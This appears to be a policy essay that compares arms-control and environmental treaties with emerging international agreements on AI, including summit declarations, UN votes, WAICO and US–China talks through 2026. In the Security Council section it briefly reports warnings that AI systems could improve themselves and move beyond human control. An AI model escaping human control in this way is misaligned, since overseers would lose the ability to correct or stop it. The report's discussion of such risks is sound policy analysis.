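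This is the selection problem, and a second essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why it is hard to solve. Some states join the treaty because they never wanted nuclear weapons. Others want them but join under pressure, and inspections then hinder them. A government may also regret that its predecessor signed, but stay in because it fears what leaving would reveal. Researchers cannot tell these states apart, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide its intentions.

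South Korea probably joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under pressure. It had a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, ratified the treaty in 1975 and then dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States, which protects South Korea, had pressed it hard to stop, so even in this well-documented case it is difficult to separate the treaty's effect from that of an ally's threats.

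In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the bias that arises because states choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used each state's observable circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar states that had not joined. The estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

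Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Two states may have similar rivals, allies and wealth, while one has secretly decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and historians disagree about when some began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a finding. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

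The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody knows by how much. Its record is also weak evidence of whether a treaty could restrain the United States or China in AI, because the NPT let both of them keep their nuclear weapons.

### Trade pressure on outsiders

Some treaties penalized states that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. A state outside the treaty risked losing both its supplies and its export markets. It could avoid these restrictions by joining or by showing that it met the same limits.

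In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea in 1992. Every country eventually joined, and the world has since phased out almost all production of these chemicals. The trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, which made the limits cheaper to accept.

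The protocol also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The scientists had found the problem by sampling air outside China, without inspecting any factories, but an AI company's training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

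The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines trade limits with inspections. Members may not send the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 the convention has also barred trade with non-members in a second group of chemicals, some of which have ordinary industrial uses. The prospect of these limits put pressure on the United States to ratify. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if their country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

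By 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remained outside despite the treaty's limits on chemical trade with non-members. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it declared. But Syria had not declared everything, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

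### Supplier groups

Export controls can fail if buyers turn to another country, so supplier countries have often coordinated them. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Members agreed on lists of goods, and each enforced them on its own companies.

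A sale in the 1980s showed how weak that arrangement could be. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union eight advanced milling machines that could shape smoother submarine propellers, making submarines quieter and harder to track. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the company relabelled the machines as simple hole-boring devices to get them past Japanese officials. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* says the buyer was a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB.

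The deal was worth about $17 million, but the Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba said the Soviet Union already had similar French machines, the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. If so, the Japanese machines did less harm than the estimate suggests, but restricted technology had been getting past CoCom's controls earlier than its members knew.

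Punishment came late. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, and Japan did so by July, after months of what a CIA officer called "foot-dragging" in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that prosecutors could no longer charge them over the machines themselves because a three-year time limit had passed.

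In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters formed a second supplier group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed on conditions for their sales. In 1992 they adopted a rule requiring buyers to place all their nuclear facilities under inspection. But in 2008, at Washington's urging, they exempted India, which had never joined the NPT. A state that is important enough may eventually get nuclear trade without accepting the treaty.

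Pakistan found another way to get nuclear technology without suppliers' approval. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took uranium centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistani buyers obtained parts from companies across Europe. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so those countries did not need the original suppliers' approval either.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries founded in 1987, had similar successes and failures. Its strictest controls cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The controls and American pressure helped end Argentina's Condor II missile project in the early 1990s. But North Korea, which was outside the group, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. Supplier groups can make a technology slower and more expensive to acquire, but they lose that power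 as buyers learn to make it themselves and start selling it to others.

### A norm that reached some non-members

A treaty may also influence countries that never join by making a weapon shameful to use. The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in 1997, bans anti-personnel landmines and relies mainly on members' own reports and public pressure. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, a survey by ICBL-CMC, a coalition that campaigns against these weapons, found that 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. It listed 12 non-members as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing mines.

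The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty but appeared to follow its norm. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than any other country to clear them. But it had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before countries signed the treaty. The same public concern may have produced both the treaty and American restraint, so the selection problem may apply to non-members too.

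That restraint has since weakened. In 2024 President Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would allow American forces to use them anywhere in the world. Russia, also a non-member, never showed similar restraint and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

Russia's conduct also drove members out of the Ottawa Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five are on or near Russia's borders, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The treaty does not allow a country to leave during a war, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, a move other members rejected.

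ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported in November that the land mine treaty still binds 162 countries. But the states that left were among those with the most to fear from a country that stayed out.

### The end of New START

Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. In 2023, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges because of American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department said in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

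New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States had not replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials wanted a broader agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

China has never accepted a limit on its strategic nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has long argued that those two countries should make deep cuts first. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no limits and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from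 unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Outsiders also undermined an earlier treaty between Washington and Moscow, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. When the United States left it in 2002, President George W. Bush said that it hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Neither threat came from Russia. A pact between the two leading powers can therefore become harder to maintain as third parties grow stronger, and an AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem.

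### The R Street argument

Some analysts conclude from this history that the United States should not sign any agreement on AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute shortly before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, bases that advice on the naval and biological weapons treaties. Japan openly left the naval treaties and built the ships it wanted, after its former partners had spent years designing their navies around the limits. Honest members of the biological weapons treaty complied while the Soviet Union, also a member, cheated.

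R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and on how little states lose by breaking an agreement, and argues that both problems are severe for AI. AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count does not reliably indicate its abilities. A research programme that keeps the rules can also look the same as one that breaks them. R Street therefore favours continued talks, crisis hotlines and voluntary norms over enforceable limits.

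The biological case supports much of this argument. Under a ban without inspections, a determined cheat hid its programme for 16 years before a defector described it. But this is evidence only against agreements without checks. Under the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors made cheating harder, although Iraq and Syria both hid things from them.

The naval case fits less well. Japan announced its exit two years in advance, so verification was not the main problem, and the treaty ended for every member when Japan left. American weakness also had domestic causes. By 1934 the US Navy was smaller than the treaties allowed, and Congress had to pass a law to build it up to the limit. R Street is right that years of restraint affect designs and shipyards, as Britain's 14-inch guns show. But Finke considers the same treaty a relative success, and would leave a right of withdrawal out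 of an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up.

R Street also compares the treaties with an ideal in which the honest side loses nothing, when it would be more useful to compare them with a world without them. Without the naval treaty, Japan could have started building earlier, though the United States could have used its much larger economy to outbuild it. Without the biological convention, the Soviet Union would probably have had a weapons programme anyway. R Street leaves out the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which changed what industries made even though many countries considered those industries valuable.

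### How frontier AI compares

Agreements have worked better when members could count what they limited. Inspectors could count missiles and weigh chemical stocks, but they had no right to look for Soviet biological weapons. Counting is not enough by itself, since Japan left the naval treaties even though everyone could measure battleships. With frontier AI, inspectors could count chips and data centres but not a model's abilities. Finke accepts that a limit on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same chips.

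Advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers than most of these technologies had. Pakistan, for example, could buy centrifuge parts from many firms. But the Toshiba sale is a warning that one dishonest supplier may be enough to defeat export controls. Finished AI models are also harder to control than milling machines were, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. As China improves its own chips, foreign suppliers will have less influence over it.

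Penalties worked best when members controlled a large market and outsiders could escape the penalty by joining. The United States and China together could use this method on a third country that needed chips. It would be harder for the United States to use it on China, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China and has less left to threaten, and those restrictions would not end automatically if China accepted safety rules. An offer to relax them might be more persuasive, since Xi asked for that in September.

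Fear of a common danger also helped. Ozone loss threatened every country, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that such fears persuaded states to accept inspections they would otherwise have refused. He assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would share that fear, partly because leading figures in the field from both countries signed a warning about extinction in 2023. The warning is evidence of what experts think, though, and neither government has yet accepted a limit on its own developers.

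Fear of a rival can also lead a state to break a treaty. Some Soviet weapons scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was still developing biological weapons in secret. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not convincingly prove it.

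## AI declarations and who has signed them

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the UN General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Assembly's president gave the figures in his closing remarks, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Governments have signed a growing number of texts on AI, but hardly any of these texts limit what a developer may build, and no binding one has both the United States and China as members.

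In the table, "outside" means that a country did not sign. That is not always a refusal, because the hosts of several summits did not invite Russia.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Main promise | Checking | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Voluntary | Study the risks of frontier AI together | None | Signed | Signed | Outside |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Voluntary | Work out when a model's risks are severe | None | Signed | Outside | Outside |
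| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | Publish risk limits and stay within them | Companies report on themselves | Several companies signed | Zhipu signed | No company signed |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Mar and Jul 2024 | Non-binding | Promote safe AI and help poorer countries use it | None | Supported | Supported | Joined consensus |
| Council of Europe convention | Sep 2024 | Binding once ratified | Keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Members' reports and national oversight | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Outside |
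| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | Voluntary | Make AI inclusive, sustainable and safe | None | Declined | Signed | Outside |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Aug 2025 | Non-binding | Yearly scientific report and yearly talks | None | Later opposed the panel | Supported | Supported |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | Voluntary | Widen access to AI | None | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Jul 2026 | Treaty | Cooperate on beneficial, safe and fair AI | None announced | Outside | Founder | Founder |
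| Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | Voluntary | Test military AI and keep the ability to switch it off | None | Author | Outside | Outside |
| REAIM summit texts on military AI | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Voluntary | Keep humans responsible for military AI | None | Signed, signed, declined | Signed, declined, declined | Outside |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | Yearly since 2023 | Non-binding | Talk about possible rules | None | For in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 | Abstained 2023–2025 | Against 2023–2025 |

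The texts that all three countries accepted, such as the 2024 UN resolutions and the New Delhi Declaration, require almost nothing of them. This fits Barrett's finding that treaties attract very wide membership only when there is little to gain. But a dozen texts are a small sample, and the hosts partly decided who could sign.

The American position also changed with the president. The Biden administration signed nearly every declaration open to it, while the Trump administration declined the Paris statement and the 2026 text on military AI and switched its vote on autonomous weapons. A country's signature on a voluntary text is therefore a poor predictor of what it will accept two years later.

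### The safety summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting, but set no limits or deadlines for developers.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China did not join the ministers' statement, but *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu signed a separate set of company commitments. Company pledges can therefore include developers whose governments have not joined an agreement.

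The Seoul commitments are the most demanding text to come out of the summits. Sixteen companies initially promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company chooses its own limit, and no outside body can punish a company that breaks its promise. Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing their limits.

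About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The statement dealt more with access, jobs and energy use than with catastrophic risks, so the American refusal shows little about how the United States would respond to a strict but narrow safety rule.

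The United States signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China, Russia and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration describes its main projects as voluntary. A day earlier Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had said that his country totally rejected global governance of AI, a position the American government evidently considered compatible with signing.

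### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Every country that joins must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of all the treaty's members.

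These duties would do little to slow a race in frontier AI. The convention exempts activities that protect national security and does not cover national defence. It also leaves out most research on systems that nobody can use yet, the stage at which companies train frontier models. Governments must address the risks from private companies, but each can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them directly or take other measures.

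The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI under President Biden but has not ratified it. The Council expelled Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine, and China took no part in the negotiations.

### Resolutions, a scientific panel and a divided vote

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that support development. The United States proposed it and China co-sponsored it. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Both passed without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and both cover only non-military AI.

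In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. Neither can inspect developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly report on what researchers know about AI's opportunities and risks but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss rules.

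The panel could still be useful if its reports narrowed disagreements between governments about how dangerous AI is, but the United States has given it little support. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and Russia, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Agreement on AI within the Assembly had weakened further by November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a committee passed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development, and РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes it as supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

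The 57 votes against the draft do not measure opposition to rules on AI. EconoTimes reports that the United States accused the draft of favouring particular technologies. The European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Many of these countries had supported the panel nine months earlier, and some may have been unwilling to follow Russia's lead on the draft.

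### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings at the time that AI systems could soon improve themselves and move beyond human control.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that no company or country could manage the danger alone. According to Roytburg, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

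Amodei's plan starts with its easiest part, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Nearly every country already belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, so the ban would add little to what governments have already promised. Verification would be difficult, and the convention has no system for it. Altman's proposal is less intrusive, since a country can report an accident without letting anyone into its data centres, but it would help only if companies and governments reported accidents that embarrassed them.

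Both men also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. This helps explain why smaller developers and poorer countries distrust the proposals, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

In his speech to the General Assembly that week, President Trump had already rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to control by an international body, but did not rule out every arrangement with a rival. The same week, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

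Unlike a treaty, a UN Security Council decision can bind every UN member under the UN Charter, including countries that object. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar decision on AI could bind countries that stay outside AI agreements. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto such a decision, so the Council could impose a rule on other countries only if all three agreed to it.

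### The fear of losing access

Pakistan's foreign minister told the same meeting that keeping human control over AI was the top priority. But Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

Others have made similar complaints. Cuba told the UN committee in November that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said countries had backed the Russian draft because they wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations.

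The objection has some merit. Anthropic, for example, argues both for safety and for a longer American lead, and a government subject to a rule cannot easily tell which aim it serves. A useful test is whether a country can regain access by meeting a safety standard. The nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol both allowed this, but American chip controls on China do not.

Still, the objection does not apply to every safety rule. A requirement to test the most powerful models before release would not deny Pakistan anything, because Pakistan does not build such models. Governments that want chips also have a reason to call any restriction unfair, whatever its purpose.

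### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has tried to turn this discontent into an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty.

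Twelve of the founding countries are in Asia and ten are in Africa, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The rest include Brazil, Venezuela and Cuba in Latin America, and Russia, Serbia and Belarus in Europe. Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos are among the Asian members. No major Western democracy joined. China presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

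The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to a "people-centered approach". It aims to promote cooperation and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The article presents safety as an aim but mentions no duty to test models, limit training or admit inspectors, and a treaty can be legally binding while requiring very little of companies in its member countries.

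WAICO could become more important if its members later gave it rules. China is a member, so a safety rule it accepted there could cover Chinese developers that an agreement among Western countries would miss. But many members joined to gain access to AI, so they have little reason to push China towards restraint. And if the rule did not cover American companies, Beijing would worry about falling behind, as Washington does now.

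### Military AI

The United States published a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. They agree to review the legality of military AI, to test it, and to make sure they can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support from the major powers. The United States and China both endorsed the text from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the next one, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Under that text, which was not binding, countries would keep humans responsible for AI weapons and share information about their oversight where national security allowed.

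#### Votes on autonomous weapons

The longest record of votes concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. These weapons don't have to use frontier AI, so the votes are only indirect evidence about limits on it.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, with 152 votes in favour. In 2024, 166 states voted in favour (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), and China was among the 15 countries that abstained. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real systems.

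Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained in 2024, possibly because they feared Russia. That fear later led all four to leave the landmine treaty.

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. The United States switched from supporting the resolution to opposing it, alongside Russia, while China abstained again. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority has stayed large since 2023.

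#### What the majority achieved

So far that majority has produced no binding rules. The main talks are in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Since 2023 an expert group there has worked on elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted its text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Nearly 130 countries agreed that month on a text that defines the weapons, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

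Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed opening formal negotiations at a conference in November, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 states backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. In 2023 the UN secretary-general had called for a binding agreement by 2026.

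Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one in another forum without the objectors, as they did with landmines. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, although it might make some autonomous weapons harder to defend in public. This approach is even less suited to frontier AI, because the United States and China develop most of it.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

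Signed texts are often vague because many governments had to agree on them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore looked at what China and the United States tell their own publics and companies, rather than at international declarations. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, draft laws, standards, company policy papers and technical reports on models.

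Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages that discussed a risk of AI or a way of governing it. Two of them independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and the team discussed any differences until it reached a consensus. The team rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it agreed partly but with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

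| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; failure in unusual conditions; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-generated content |
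| Weak | Privacy | Limits on data and compute; disclosure of information; risk assessments; legal liability; pilot projects |

The countries agree most on measures that require little of developers and least on several that an international limit would need. The study rated overlap as weak on limits on data and compute, which include a cap on training compute such as Finke proposes. It also rated overlap as weak on disclosure, which verification depends on.

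Even the moderate ratings can hide large differences. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but classed it with gambling and pornography as illegal content. The test in American documents was whether a model would make building a chemical weapon easier than an internet search would. Both countries call what they test for dangerous, but a model could pass one test and fail the other. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them.

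Siddiqui and colleagues see enough common ground for talks on testing, technical standards and keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but they do not claim this overlap proves that either government would accept limits. Their data also give reasons for caution. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump cancelled in January 2025. Much of the agreement the study found therefore involves an American policy that no longer exists. On the Chinese side, 13 of the 30 documents came from companies, which cannot commit their government.

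Domestic regulation also differs from a commitment to a rival country. Chinese companies must already file certain algorithms and security assessments with the government. Beijing can require this without giving up any control over its companies, but letting American inspectors see the filings would reveal information it might prefer to keep secret.

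## US–China talks on AI since 2023

The United States and China can also negotiate directly, without needing the consent of dozens of other governments. Since 2023 they have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to hold regular official talks on AI and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. American officials also describe an understanding about military decisions, but China's account of the same meeting does not include it. Neither government has published a way to verify any of this.

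### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A director from the White House National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than its arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington treated them as a national security matter.

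The two governments issued separate summaries rather than a joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to take the lead on AI rules, which the United States did not endorse.

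Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still counted the affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The promise was easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear strike. It does not rule out using AI to detect an incoming attack or advise a president on how to respond, and bad advice could lead a human to a terrible decision. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects the views of several Chinese scholars. One of them, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

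### Two years without a second round

After Geneva, officials held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years. Asia Society blames the change of American president. The talks had depended on diplomats and White House staff, and no permanent body carried on the work when they left. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration showed little interest in AI safety talks and argued with China mainly about chips.

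Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva talks, so the change of president cannot explain why there was no second round in 2024. China's objections in Geneva suggest that another obstacle was Beijing's wish to discuss American restrictions, which Washington regarded as its own decision.

### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

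The talks took four months to begin. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan, as part of the trade talks he leads with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Export controls on chips were not on the agenda. Chinese state radio later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. On 24 September, when a reporter asked whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman suggested asking the responsible department.

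Trump and Xi met at the White House the same day. In Xinhua's readout, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also said that they should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, probably referring to chip controls. According to the readout, Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and called for more cooperation. That sounds warmer than his post from that morning, in which he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

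#### The two texts of September

The results appeared in two documents, an American fact sheet and an eight-point list published by Chinese state television. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US dialogue on artificial intelligence |
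| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing on this point |
| Limits on developers | None | None |
| Verification | None | None |

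The practical terms match almost word for word, leaving little doubt about what the two sides accepted. The sides differ mainly on the name. When a reporter asked about the name, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all sides could discuss the question further. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English bulletin on the agreement, used only "artificial intelligence". China therefore seems to tolerate the American term without having adopted it.

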